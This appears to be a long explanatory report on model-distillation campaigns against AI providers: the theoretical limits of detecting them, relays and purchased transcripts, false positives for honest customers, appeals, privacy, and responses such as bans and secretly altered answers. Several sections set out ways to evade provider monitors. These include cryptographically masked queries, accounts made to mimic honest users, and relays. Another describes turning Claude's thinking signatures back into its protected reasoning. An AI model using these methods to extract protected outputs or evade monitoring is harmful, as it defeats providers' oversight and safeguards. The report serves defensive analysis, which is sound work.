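The researchers then trained a detector to tell ImageNet photographs from the pictures that each classifier normally handles. It judged each picture separately, so using many accounts would not help a copier. For a traffic-sign classifier, it caught 99% of the copier's pictures and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. For a classifier with 256 categories, it caught only 63% of the copier's pictures and wrongly flagged 44% of honest ones. ImageNet includes 42% of those categories, so the copier's photographs often resembled an honest customer's.

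Atli and colleagues argue that the detector would do no better than chance against a copier with many images like those in normal queries, and that every method based on spotting unfamiliar inputs has this limit. They did not test this, but the reasoning seems sound, because the copier's queries would lack the difference that the detector looks for. A general-purpose language model is even more exposed, since almost any subject is normal for it.

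*DistillGuard* describes a distillation query as indistinguishable from a legitimate one at the API level. This is fair for most single queries but too strong for whole campaigns.

### Queries disguised by cryptography

For some simple models, a copier can also design queries that no practical monitor can recognise, as Canetti and Karchmer (2021) showed in *Covert Learning*. Someone who watches all the queries and answers learns no more than they would from random examples of the model's behaviour.

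The method hides each query by adding a mask to it. Suppose a model takes four bits and outputs 1 if the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd, and 0 if it is even. The copier wants the output for 1000 and has already sent two random strings, 0110 and 0011, for which the model returned 1 and 0. Adding those strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 counted as 0, gives the mask 0101. The copier adds the mask to 1000 and sends the result, 1101. If the model outputs 1, the copier adds this to the two earlier outputs in the same way, 1 + 1 + 0, and gets 0, the output for 1000.

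A monitor could work out this mask from the earlier queries, so the copier also flips a few of the mask's bits at random. To remove the mask, the monitor would then have to solve learning parity with noise, a problem cryptographers believe is very hard. Canetti and Karchmer extended the method to decision trees by combining the answers to many masked queries.

Karchmer applied the idea to monitoring in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). An observational defence is meant to detect extraction from the distribution of a client's queries. It is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches copiers and stops them from reconstructing the model. The theorem is that no efficient defence meeting a basic form of completeness can also be sound for models computable by polynomial-size decision trees,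 whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs. The proof relies on the unproven assumption that learning parity with noise stays hard even for algorithms allowed much more than polynomial time.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't describe a practical attack on a chatbot. The disguised queries in Canetti and Karchmer's construction look like random bit strings, and a prompt of random characters would stand out. Karchmer extended the disguise to some other input distributions, but only for functions that depend on very few of their inputs. The theorem also considers only the queries, not payment records or other information.

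*Theoretical Limits* also suggests that a provider could in principle protect a model by accepting only the kinds of query that honest clients send, if nobody could learn the model from those queries. That condition does not seem to hold for language models, because laboratories have trained on the answers to ordinary users' requests.

### When honest groups behave the same way

Khilar proved a simpler limit that applies to any kind of model. If an honest group that behaves exactly like the campaign is present in a fraction *p* of weeks, a test that raises false alarms in at most a fraction *a* of weeks detects the campaign with probability at most *a/p*.

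If a monitor has a false alarm rate of 1% and an honest group appears in 10% of weeks, then over 1,000 weeks without a campaign, the group would appear in about 100 and the monitor would raise about ten false alarms. Even if all ten fall in weeks when the group is present, the monitor flags the group only 10% of the time. It can't flag a campaign with identical traffic more often than that, so its detection rate for such a campaign is at most 1%/10%, or 10%.

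If the honest group appeared in half of all weeks, the limit would be 2%. If it appeared in one week in 200, a/p would be above 100%, so the bound would impose no limit. A provider could raise the limit in the first example to 50% by accepting false alarms in 5% of weeks, but it would then investigate an innocent group about once every 20 weeks.

The bound holds only if the honest group and the campaign match in everything the monitor measures, including how their accounts vary together, and the group's behaviour is independent of everyone else's that week. A better statistical method can't overcome the bound, but measuring something new can, if honest groups and campaigns differ on it. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda et al. derived upper limits on detection for the related problem of catching people who repeatedly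 query a classifier to find inputs that fool it.

### A slight excess of useful queries

A copier who wants a particular ability will usually send more queries about it than other users do. The hardest campaign to detect uses prompts that real users already send and changes only the proportions. Khilar calculated how many queries a monitor would need to notice the change. If useful topics make up a share u of ordinary queries and a share c of the campaign's, each query provides on average this much evidence:

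d = c ln(c/u) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − u))

A test with false alarm rate a needs at least about ln(1/a)/d queries on average to detect the campaign. In WildChat, the public chat log that Khilar used, 1.48% of queries were the kind of mathematics the campaign wanted. If the campaign raises that share to 2%, d is about 0.00084. With a false alarm rate of 1%, ln(1/a) is about 4.6, so detection takes at least about 5,500 queries on average, even if the provider already knows which accounts to watch.

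That is a little over three weeks at the 1,640 queries a week in Khilar's simulations. By then, the campaign would have collected about 110 useful answers, only 29 more than an ordinary mixture of queries would have yielded. Khilar calculates that over 12 weeks the campaign could collect about 51 extra answers before an ideal monitor caught it. The number of extra answers grows with the square root of the number of queries, so doubling it would take four times as many queries.

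If half the queries concerned mathematics, d would be about 1.4, and an ideal monitor would need only three or four queries. Real monitors perform much worse. The formula treats honest queries as independent draws from one overall mixture, but a student might ask only mathematics questions for an evening. The provider also doesn't usually know which accounts to watch.

A copier can exploit both facts by making each account look like one of those students. In WildChat, about 0.25% of accounts in a given week were mainly interested in this kind of mathematics, or 250 in a population of 100,000. That number would vary by about 16 from week to week by chance. Khilar estimates that a copier could add about 14 such accounts for 12 weeks before a monitor that counts them would notice. At 33 queries a week each, they could collect a few thousand useful answers, compared with 51 extra ones in the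 first calculation.

The number of accounts a copier can hide this way grows with the square root of the total number of accounts, so a copier could hide about 140 among ten million. The number may be higher, because the calculation assumes that honest users act independently. An exam season, for example, would make the weekly count vary much more.

### What hiding costs the copier

To measure how useful hidden campaigns were, Khilar trained a small student model (360 million parameters) on the prompts and answers that each campaign would collect. Before this training, the student solved 14 of the 400 school-level mathematics problems in the test, or 3.5%. The table shows the improvement after 3,000 queries.

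| Campaign | Gain in percentage points | Share of the full gain | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated mathematics questions | 10.4 | 100% | Yes |
| The same, with half padding | 7.6 | 73% | By one version of the monitor |
| Mathematics problems rewritten in users' style | 4.4 | 42% | No |
| Real users' prompts, half of them mathematics | 2.2 | 21% | No |

Every campaign that evaded all the detectors therefore kept at most 42% of the gain. The copier struggled to find prompts that were both useful and natural. For the third campaign, Khilar had a language model rewrite 5,000 problems in the style of real WildChat messages, but a classifier labeled only 395 of them real. Khilar then selected rewrites to match real mathematics prompts as closely as possible, repeating some. The resulting set was only as varied as a set of 151 different prompts.

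This measurement is useful, but the 42% figure could easily be wrong for a real campaign. Khilar used one student and one test, and trained each version only twice. The hidden campaigns' gains were 4 to 18 extra problems solved. The model that rewrote the prompts had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a leading model would probably imitate users much better. The answers came from datasets and old ChatGPT logs instead of a live teacher, so some of the differences may reflect answer quality.

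Hiding the prompts with padding also did not reduce the gain when the student already had most of the skill. A different student, which solved about a third of the problems before training, gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics prompts and no more from 900. Khilar attributes this to such a student learning mainly how to present its answers, which takes few examples. A large laboratory's model probably has many of the skills that the laboratory wants to improve, so hiding might reduce its gain much less than it reduced the small student's.

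Detection doesn't necessarily prevent copying either. An undisguised campaign had already gained 8.8 points when it triggered an alarm after its first week. The running-total alarm took three weeks, and by then the gain was 12.7 points.

### Relays

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing a copier partly by its query budget and its data budget. In those terms, Khilar's hidden campaigns had enough query budget but were short of data. A relay, which forwards real users' requests to the target model and keeps the answers, doesn't have that shortage because its users supply new prompts every day. Many of those prompts involve the work that customers want a model to do well.

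A relay whose accounts behaved just like ordinary accounts would also be the worst case for the a/p bound. A matching honest group would be present every week, so p would be 100% and the detection rate could not exceed the false alarm rate. Khilar did not simulate a relay and calls doing so the most important remaining experiment.

Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, displayed the answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The operation lasted ten days and involved almost 300,000 requests from 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. These requests were a small part of the more than 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot between May and July 2026, and the rest may have been easier to recognise.

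Collecting Claude's protected reasoning took an extra, less natural step. Claude returns a coded reference called a thinking signature in place of the raw reasoning. Moonshot saved these signatures, started new sessions and had Claude turn them back into the full reasoning. A provider can look for signatures that reappear in a session where they don't belong, even if the original request was ordinary. A relay operator that trained only on the final answers would not leave this trace.

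According to Anthropic, DeepSeek searched incoming requests for text that identified coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, tagged the users of those tools, and forwarded some of their requests to Claude Opus. This selection would have given DeepSeek a high proportion of valuable coding tasks. It also makes the traffic less typical of users overall, but no less typical of Claude's customers, many of whom use the same tools.

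Xiaomi saved its users' conversations with its own MiMo models and later replayed them through Claude. Anthropic found no indication that Xiaomi gave Claude's responses to those users. Xiaomi offered one MiMo model free and then extended the offer, and Anthropic suspects it did so partly to attract developers whose sessions it could replay. Most of the replaying began just as the free period was ending. The timing suggests this motive but doesn't establish it, because a free trial is also an ordinary way to launch a product.

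### Purchased transcripts

Anthropic says SenseTime's training data included Claude transcripts bought from data vendors, so SenseTime did not send those queries itself. The original users had reached Claude through applications or routing services that logged their conversations and sold them. Each request came from a real person seeking help, and Anthropic could not have told from its contents that a laboratory would later buy the answer.

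The proxy service that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax comes close to this. Its customers choose Claude or an OpenAI model themselves, so the service doesn't need to hide the source of the answers. If MiniMax keeps the exchanges, as Anthropic infers, the traffic still looks like that of any other reseller with the same customers.

A provider may still catch the intermediary for using false identities or stolen keys. It can also look for signs of copying in the finished student. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes research on watermarks, identifiable signals in a model's answers that may show up in models trained on those answers. Watermarks could work even if the copier bought the transcripts, since it doesn't matter who sent the queries. Atli and colleagues recommended more work on watermarks after concluding that a capable copier could avoid detection. A watermark provides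 evidence only after the copying has happened, and an outsider needs access to the student to test for it.

### What could still expose a relay

Real relays may not match ordinary traffic perfectly, because one account might carry requests from a programmer in Berlin, a student in Jakarta and a bank in São Paulo within an hour. Khilar's simulated accounts also mixed prompts from many real users, which made each account less focused than a single person's. One version of the monitor scored weeks with these accounts above ordinary weeks 88% of the time, but the difference was too small for it to catch any of them at a false alarm rate of about 2%.

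Long conversations may provide a clearer sign, because many applications resend the whole conversation with every new message. If a relay sends each message through whichever account is free, an account may deliver the ninth message of a conversation whose first eight went through other accounts. The provider can find these cases by comparing hashes of the earlier messages. A company that spreads its requests over several accounts would produce the same pattern, and a relay can avoid it by keeping each user on one account. At six requests per account per day, Moonshot could plausibly have done that.

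A mixture of unrelated users on one account is suspicious mainly when the account holder claims to be an individual. An honest company's support chatbot serves thousands of strangers through a single account, so anyone checking for such a mixture also has to know what kind of customer holds the account.

Timing is more useful for detecting replays than live relays. A replay can send the next message before anyone could have read the previous answer, while a live relay has natural pauses because people are reading and typing. Moonshot's accounts mostly appeared to be in Singapore, which shares China's time zone, and Japan, which is one hour ahead, so the daily rhythm of its Chinese users would have looked normal.

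Randomised throttling might not expose a live relay either. The test relies on work moving to other accounts, and Moonshot could instead let Kimi answer the requests that Claude refused. It would lose some training data, but its customers would probably notice little.

Khilar also simulated a test in which the provider marked each answer by ending it with one of four equivalent suggestions for a follow-up question, chosen at random, then checked whether other accounts later used those suggestions. When a campaign followed 10% of the suggestions, the test detected it within four weeks in 62% of runs. It never detected a campaign that sent a fixed set of prompts, and it flagged honest teams that shared answers just as often as it flagged the campaign. The test might suit a relay that moves users between accounts, since people do follow suggestions, but Khilar did not try it on one.

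Metadata is more promising because the a/p bound applies only to what the monitor measures. Moonshot's users supplied natural prompts, but 5,380 accounts still needed identities, payment methods and network connections. Linking the accounts would not show which of a proxy service's customers is a laboratory.

Evidence can build up over time if a relay differs even slightly from ordinary traffic, but not if it matches that traffic exactly. By the same formula as before, an ideal monitor that knew which accounts were Moonshot's could notice about 200 extra mathematics questions among 300,000 requests, which would raise the share of mathematics questions from 1.48% to about 1.55%. No provider knows its normal traffic that precisely, because honest users' interests shift by more than this from week to week.

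A provider could also test a suspected relay from outside. Its staff could use Kimi as ordinary customers, send messages containing unusual phrases, and search Claude's traffic for those phrases. If the relay forwarded 5% of requests at random, 100 test messages would have a 99% chance of producing at least one match. For a relay like DeepSeek's, testers would have to use the coding tools it selects for, and Xiaomi's replays might appear only weeks later. A match would be strong evidence that the message was forwarded, but not that anyone had trained on the answer.

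Anthropic has not said how it discovered the relays. Its description of how DeepSeek tagged users suggests the company saw some of DeepSeek's software or internal records, because the forwarded requests alone would not normally reveal how DeepSeek chose them.

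## Telling a campaign from legitimate heavy use

A relay is hard to detect because its traffic looks like ordinary use. Some honest customers can also be mistaken for a campaign because their normal work resembles extraction.

### What the contract allows

Whether a customer may train a model on a provider's answers depends on the contract. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement gave customers ownership of the answers but barred them from using those answers to develop competing models, except under a "Permitted Exception". Under the exceptions in OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which appear to be older, customers could fine-tune models that OpenAI supplied. They could also train models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they did not distribute or sell them.

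Google's terms for Gemini also ban developing competing models. Anthropic restricts this too, according to the *Refusals and fallback* page of its technical documentation.

Suppose an online shop sends a model a million old customer emails, asks it to categorize each one, and trains a small classifier on the answers. This is distillation, and it takes more requests than Zhipu's ten-day extraction run in June. Under the older OpenAI terms, the shop could use the classifier to sort its own email but could not sell it to other shops. The traffic would be the same whether or not the shop sold the classifier, so the provider can't judge the shop from its queries alone. The monitoring team also needs to know which customers have negotiated special permission.

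### Evaluators and researchers

People who run benchmarks (standard tests of a model's ability) send hundreds or thousands of hard questions in one format, often from several accounts to finish sooner. Khilar measured how easily this traffic triggers false alarms for extraction by simulating honest groups of accounts that ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Groups of three or ten accounts set off the plain monitor in 79% to 80% of the development weeks, as often as distillation did. The table gives the results for the 17 later weeks.

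| Monitor | Mathematics campaign, 50 accounts | Honest benchmark, 3 accounts | Honest benchmark, 10 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86% | 88% | 87% |
| Hollowed, one group | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| Hollowed, up to 20 groups | 97% | 93% | 97% |

The one-group hollowed monitor responds to many accounts moving together, so it flagged the smallest teams less often, but it still flagged every team of ten. The plain monitor flagged runs of MMLU, a benchmark that covers dozens of subjects, in only 2% to 7% of development weeks. This low rate is not very reassuring, because the monitor also missed campaigns that covered many kinds of task.

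Khilar also tried to narrow the search to accounts whose sequence of topics was unusually predictable or unpredictable. The filter kept every honest evaluation account but only 13% of the colluding ones, so it would have made the problem worse.

The questions themselves are better evidence. Public benchmarks usually separate test questions from training questions. A copier has a reason to avoid the test questions, because training a student model on them would make its benchmark score meaningless. The provider can therefore compare the queries with the published test set and see whether the traffic stops when the set runs out. This doesn't work for private benchmarks, whose owners keep the questions secret.

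Safety evaluators are harder to recognise because they misuse the model on purpose. They may try dozens of ways to obtain its protected reasoning, and use ordinary accounts to see what the public would see. Their behaviour after a technique works is more informative, because an evaluator normally needs only a few examples before reporting the weakness, while someone copying the model starts using the technique on a large scale.

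Academic researchers sometimes collect training data. Stanford researchers used an OpenAI model's answers to build Alpaca, the set of broad instructions in Khilar's tests, and anyone can download it. Such a project might look to the provider like a new account sending a burst of varied tasks from a university network. A named supervisor and a study plan that matches the volume of queries would support an innocent explanation, but a competitor could still train on the data after publication.

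### Businesses that look like harvesters

A company that labels data or generates synthetic data runs one prompt template over a long list of inputs, as someone harvesting outputs to train a model does. A narrow subject, such as a retailer's own return codes, suggests an innocent purpose. Contractors that label data for other companies are harder to judge, because the client may be an AI laboratory and the contractor may not know what the labels are for.

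Traffic from a fleet of coding agents has much the same hours, volume and prompt templates as a campaign to copy a model's coding skills. But a legitimate company's agents tend to work on the same code for months, with each day's requests building on earlier changes. Someone copying a model needs many separate tasks, and may restart each one 16 times from the same point to compare the attempts. Some legitimate developers also run several attempts at a task, but they usually pick one and continue from there.

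Resellers and model routers send requests from many strangers through a few accounts, as proxy services do. OpenAI's agreement allowed customers to build applications for their own users but not to resell access to their accounts or trade API keys. OpenAI also has authorised resellers, so the provider should first check whether the account holder has a reseller contract. A reseller that charges far less than it pays may be using stolen keys or selling its customers' conversations.

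A router could also attach a fixed code to each customer's requests without revealing the customer's name. The provider could then put each customer's queries in a separate traffic window. The provider would have to trust the router, because a dishonest one could give a single laboratory hundreds of codes.

### Why rare campaigns produce so many false alarms

Even a very accurate detector can flag more honest customers than copiers. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to campaigns, and its detector flags 90% of campaign accounts and 0.1% of honest ones:

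- campaign accounts flagged: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900
- honest accounts flagged: 999,000 × 0.001 = 999
- precision: 900 / (900 + 999) = 47%

If only 100 of the accounts belonged to campaigns, only about 8% of flagged accounts would be campaign accounts. Running the test every week would add false alarms. If the errors were independent, the provider would flag about 5% of honest accounts, or roughly 50,000 customers, at least once in a year.

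A false positive rate of 0.1% is not pessimistic, since Khilar estimates that the monitor examining up to 20 groups would flag about 160 honest accounts a week in a population of 100,000, or 0.16%.

Suppose the 90% and 0.1% apply to requests instead. Each honest account sends 200 requests a week, and each campaign account sends 2,000, all for harvesting. The table compares the original calculation with two ways of counting the results.

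| Detector judges | Provider counts | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Flagged accounts | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| Requests | Flagged requests | 1,800,000 | 199,800 | 90% |
| Requests | Accounts with at least one flag | 1,000 | About 181,000 | 0.5% |

The provider could truthfully report that 90% of flagged requests came from campaigns, even though more than 99% of flagged accounts were innocent. If it banned accounts after one flag, it would lose almost a fifth of its honest customers in a week.

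A provider could wait until an account has five flags before acting on it. If false flags fell at random, only two or three honest accounts would reach five in a week, while every campaign account would have about 1,800. But false flags tend to fall on certain customers, such as a company that marks language exams. Anthropic estimated that its safeguards against building competing models would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). If all of that traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they sent an average number of requests, the safeguards would affect 30% of their requests.

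In the invented example, the 199,800 false flags could cover every request from 999 honest accounts. All 999 would then exceed the limit of five, and precision would be about 50%.

### What mistakes cost honest developers

Well-documented cases of a provider wrongly banning a customer for distillation are hard to find. Such bans may be rare, or they may go undocumented because a small customer can't easily prove what it did with the answers.

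The downsides of milder measures are clearer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) described new defences that the company estimates have reduced the data harvested by around 90% to 99%. Some of these defences also affect honest developers.

Thinking blocks are encrypted records of Claude's reasoning that a customer's software sends back with each new message. Someone trying to copy Claude could edit the conversation before a block and get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* says the API now returns an error if the earlier messages, tools or instructions have changed. The rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other models, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026.

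Legitimate software also edits conversations. An agent may replace old messages with a summary to save space, insert reminders, or change its tools halfway through a task. Developers may have to rewrite these features. They can choose to have the API drop the affected reasoning blocks instead, but Claude then continues without them and may use many more tokens. Anthropic started with new accounts because distillation-related abuse was most concentrated there, so an honest start-up could face extra work or token use that an established competitor avoided.

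Developers can set off Anthropic's classifier for reasoning extraction by accident, commonly by having the model fill in a scratchpad before answering or by including a "reasoning" field in structured output. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation of the answer or reading a summary of the reasoning instead. That may be enough for many applications, but not for a developer who needs the full reasoning to find an error.

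A blocked request can cost money even if the model writes nothing. In June, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, customers usually paid no token costs when Fable 5 refused a request and another model took over. By the autumn, Anthropic was charging for refusals it attributed to reasoning extraction or the development of competing models, though it acknowledged that harmless machine-learning work could trigger the second kind of refusal.

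In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, written for a Chinese financial news site, 许 reports that on 24 September Anthropic resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards with a false positive rate below 0.1%. The company acknowledged that it would charge for some wrongly blocked requests. If the 0.1% refers to requests, a company that sends 10,000 a day could have up to ten wrongly blocked each day.

Automatic retries could make this worse. If an agent sends a 50,000-token request 20 times and Claude refuses it each time, the customer pays $5 at a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens and gets no answer. As 许 reports, Anthropic also sets tighter usage limits for accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning, so a badly written program that keeps retrying might look like a persistent attempt to copy the model.

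A customer can at least challenge a visible refusal. Anthropic did not at first tell users when its safeguards against building competing models weakened Fable 5's answers, but it apologised and made the safeguards visible (Willison, 2026).

### Reviewing a flagged account

The provider's response should depend on the strength of the evidence. A weak signal, such as an unusual number of mathematics questions, might only trigger further automatic checks that the customer never notices. Suppose the provider checks the 1,899 accounts flagged in the first example for shared cards and devices. If 80% of the campaign accounts and 5% of the honest ones share them, the check leaves 720 campaign accounts and about 50 honest ones, which raises precision from 47% to 94%.

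That improvement depends on the two checks making independent errors. An honest evaluation team could easily fail both, because its members might use the same company card and run the same benchmark.

A person should then examine the remaining accounts. Reviewing the 770 accounts at 20 minutes each would take about 257 hours, compared with 633 hours for all 1,899. Khilar also recommends human review before any enforcement. Reviewers can write down the most plausible innocent explanation for each account and look for evidence against it. The provider could include some accounts it knows to be honest, to find out how often reviewers misjudge them.

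If an innocent explanation is still plausible, the provider can ask the customer about the traffic. The most useful questions have answers the provider can check, such as which benchmark the customer is running and when it will finish. If the customer says Friday but the queries continue for another three weeks, the explanation looks much weaker. Asking also warns a customer who is copying the model, and they may move the work to accounts the provider hasn't found, so a provider with strong evidence of a campaign may reasonably decide not to ask.

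Requiring proof of identity makes fake accounts harder to create, since an operator with 5,000 of them would need 5,000 convincing identities. But it doesn't show how a verified customer uses the model's answers, and some honest customers will fail the check because they lack the documents the provider accepts.

Evaluators and researchers could register with the provider before starting, giving their accounts, dates and expected number of queries. This would also make campaigns easier to detect. In the earlier example of the a/p bound, honest groups identical to a campaign appeared in 10% of weeks and limited detection to 10%. If nine in ten of those groups registered and the provider excluded them, the rest would appear in about 1% of weeks, and the bound would no longer limit detection.

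A copier could register too, so the provider should exclude only the accounts and volume that the registration covers. Some evaluators have good reasons not to register. A provider that knew which accounts were running a test could give them better answers, and critics of the company might fear losing access. An independent organisation could keep the register and tell the provider only whether a flagged group is on it.

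### Appeals

OpenAI's 2025 agreement required it to make reasonable efforts to notify customers before suspending them, but allowed it to act without notice where reasonably necessary. OpenAI also had to make reasonable efforts to help restore access after verifying that the customer had resolved the problem. This restoration process suits a customer who broke a rule and then stopped, but a wrongly accused customer has nothing to resolve and needs someone to reconsider the evidence.

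The agreement also allowed 60 days for informal talks in a dispute. A company whose product depends on the API might not survive that long without it. The provider could reduce the harm by allowing limited use during an appeal, perhaps capped at the customer's normal volume before the alarm.

For a single refusal, Anthropic tells customers to reword the prompt and, if that fails, to contact support with the request's ID. If a customer appeals an account closure, the reviewer should ideally be someone who did not make the original decision. The customer also needs to know roughly what the accusation is. The provider could explain that 12 linked accounts repeatedly asked for full reasoning, but not reveal how it linked them.

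The provider can also use successful appeals to estimate its false positive rate. This estimate is only a minimum, because some honest customers will move to a competitor instead of appealing.

### The privacy cost of monitoring

Prompts can contain medical questions, unreleased code or legal advice, and most of the prompts a monitor processes come from customers nobody suspects. OpenAI's agreement allowed it to use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, which could cover checking prompts for extraction. Customers may still object to employees reading their prompts.

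The order of the checks affects how many prompts reviewers read. If reviewers sampled 50 prompts from each of the 1,899 flagged accounts, they would read about 50,000 from honest customers. Checking cards and devices first would reduce this to about 2,500.

Khilar warns that monitors pooling queries from many customers can also open side channels, which let outsiders infer private information from how a system behaves. For example, someone might send questions about a secret merger from one group of accounts and questions about something else from a similar group. If the provider blocks the first group sooner, that could suggest other customers were also asking about the merger.

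A provider can store hashes instead of prompts, although anyone who guesses the exact text can check the guess against its hash. Anthropic already keeps a hash of a conversation for about an hour to remember which model took over after a refusal, and does not store the messages for this purpose. An extraction monitor could keep hashes and counts for months but delete the prompts after a few days. But a wrongly banned customer might need the deleted prompts to prove its innocence.

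A false accusation can also reduce a customer's privacy. Under its agreement, OpenAI normally deleted a customer's content within 30 days of the contract ending, but it could keep content it considered abusive. After a suspension or termination, it could also share information about that content where reasonably necessary to protect its services or others from harm. A provider could limit the damage from mistakes by waiting for human review before sharing anything with other companies.

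A measure against copying can also protect privacy. On several recent Claude models, only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, can use the reasoning inside. Anthropic says this makes it harder for copiers to move harvested transcripts to new accounts after a ban. It also helps protect any private information in the reasoning if an honest customer's transcript leaks.

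## Responding to a suspected campaign

When a reviewer decides that a group of accounts probably belongs to a campaign, the provider must choose how to respond and how soon. It can close the accounts, but some operators have software that reroutes their requests as soon as that happens.

### The options after a flag

The provider can combine most of these responses, starting with the ones that are easiest to reverse.

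| Response | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | Reveals more accounts and what the campaign wants | The copier keeps collecting answers |
| Slow the traffic | Limits the loss and is easy to undo | The operator can add accounts |
| Demand proof of identity | Most honest customers can clear themselves | Warns the operator |
| Block matching requests | Leaves the customer's other work alone | Shows the operator which prompts fail |
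| Ban accounts singly | Quick, and needs evidence about only one account | The operator replaces each one |
| Ban the whole group at once | Can leave the operator short of accounts | Takes time to prepare, and a mistake affects many customers |
| Notify the cloud platform | Reaches accounts the developer can't identify | Depends on the platform's cooperation |
| Share indicators with other providers | Helps them find their part of the campaign | A mistake can spread |
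| Publish | Warns everyone else | Shows the operator what the provider knows |

The effect of a traffic limit depends on how many requests each account sends. A cap of 100 requests a day would have cut traffic from the average Zhipu account, which sent about 280 a day, by almost two-thirds. It would not have affected the average account in Moonshot's relay, which sent about six a day.

Providers can apply identity checks to a whole type of account as well as to individual suspects. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that operators most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. However, honest students and new companies also face the extra checks.

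If a campaign depends on a technical weakness, fixing that weakness may achieve more than closing accounts. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (Reuters, via Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safeguards restricting access to Claude's reasoning cut harvested data by 90% to 99%. Such a restriction can work even on accounts the provider has not identified. But the estimate appears to count reasoning tokens, not final answers, and can include only extraction Anthropic knows about.

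### Acting early or waiting

Acting at once limits the provider's loss, but waiting lets it close more accounts together. A hypothetical example shows why the number closed together matters. A campaign has 1,000 accounts, each sending 300 requests a day. The provider can identify 100 of these accounts a day, and the campaign's operator can open up to 100 replacements a day.

In a hypothetical campaign, the operator runs 1,000 accounts that each make 300 exchanges a day, and can replace 100 banned accounts a day. If the provider bans 100 accounts every morning, an average of 50 are missing at any time, which prevents 270,000 exchanges over 18 days. If the provider instead waits nine days and bans 900 accounts together, the operator needs another nine days to replace them. An average of 450 accounts are missing during that time, which prevents 1,215,000 exchanges over the same 18 days, or 4.5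 times as many.

The advantage of waiting disappears if the campaign needs only nine days, because by then daily bans would have prevented 135,000 exchanges and waiting would have prevented none. This is a realistic risk, since Zhipu's run lasted ten days. The first answers may also be the most valuable, since Khilar's student model made more than two-thirds of its three-week gain in the first week.

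A mass ban also achieves little if the operator has spare accounts ready, as Alibaba's operators apparently did. If the operator in the example could replace all 900 accounts within a day, the ban would prevent only 135,000 exchanges, less than half a day's traffic. Tightening sign-up checks just before a ban would make replacements slower to obtain.

Watching a campaign can also show the provider how the copier uses the answers. Anthropic says that catching MiniMax's campaign early let it see the whole process, from generating data to launching the model. It does not say whether it delayed any bans to do so.

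The provider can fix a leak of protected reasoning immediately and slow the busiest accounts, but delay the bans while it looks for the rest of the group. It should set a deadline for the bans in advance, because there will nearly always be another account to find. It could also plan to ban the accounts sooner if the daily number of newly linked accounts falls sharply, since waiting would then reveal little more.

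### When the operator switches routes

On 8 September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI issued their joint advisory, numbered AA26-251A. They recommended that US AI companies take three immediate actions:

- detect and mitigate suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour;
- subtly alter responses to suspected distillation attempts, so that the copier gains less from them;
- share intelligence, so that companies can connect activity across model developers, cloud platforms and API aggregators.

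The operators' automated failover helps explain why the agencies recommend more than bans. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that central systems choose among APIs, cloud providers and aggregators according to availability and quotas. When a ban makes a request fail, such a system can mark that route as unavailable and send the same request by another route, perhaps within seconds, much as it would during an outage.

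A developer that bans accounts only on its own API may push the campaign onto a cloud platform, where the developer can see less. Wes (2026) argues in the security blog post *The Model Was Not Breached. It Was Mined* that defenders should map the campaign that keeps obtaining answers instead of judging isolated prompts. That is sensible, but no developer can by itself map the part of a campaign that runs on cloud platforms.

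Before a mass ban, the developer can give the cloud company identifiers such as a client name, a range of IP addresses or the hash of a fixed prompt. The cloud company can then search for matching accounts, check them against its own records and act at the same time as the developer. Acting even a day earlier would warn the operator, while acting a day later would let the operator move its traffic to the cloud accounts that were still open.

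Instead of blocking an aggregator, the developer could ask it to find and close the account that sent the suspicious requests.

### Whether to alter answers secretly

The agencies' advice to alter answers is the most disputed of the three recommendations. According to SecureWorld, the agencies advise providers not to tell the account holder about the change, because a suspected distiller who knew could find a way around it. They say providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators.

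The case for altering answers secretly is that an operator's software can switch accounts automatically when it detects a block. A refusal or a ban produces an error that the software can recognise immediately. An altered answer looks like a success, so the operator may keep using the same account, paying for its answers and training on them. This also gives the provider time to look for other accounts. If the operator later discovers the change, it may have to recheck everything it collected, because it won't know when the alteration began.

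However, operators may detect a secret countermeasure. The same advisory says that the companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". An operator could, for example, regularly send 400 problems with known answers. If the model normally solves 90% of them, it should get about 360 right, typically give or take six. A drop to 80% would mean about 320 correct answers, which the operator would easily notice. A drop to 89% would mean about 356, which could pass for chance variation but would barely reduce the value of the data.

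This test would not reveal changes that leave the answers correct. SecureWorld says the agencies suggest such changes, including less detailed reasoning and a different valid method. These would also do less harm to an innocent customer, but it is less certain how much they would hurt a copier, especially one that mainly wants the final answers.

The main objection to giving suspected accounts worse answers is that it may harm innocent customers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that providers would be giving customers worse service on suspicion, without proof, and that those customers would have "no way to know". A developer might spend days looking for a fault in its own software, or pass the weaker answers on to its customers, while paying full price for them.

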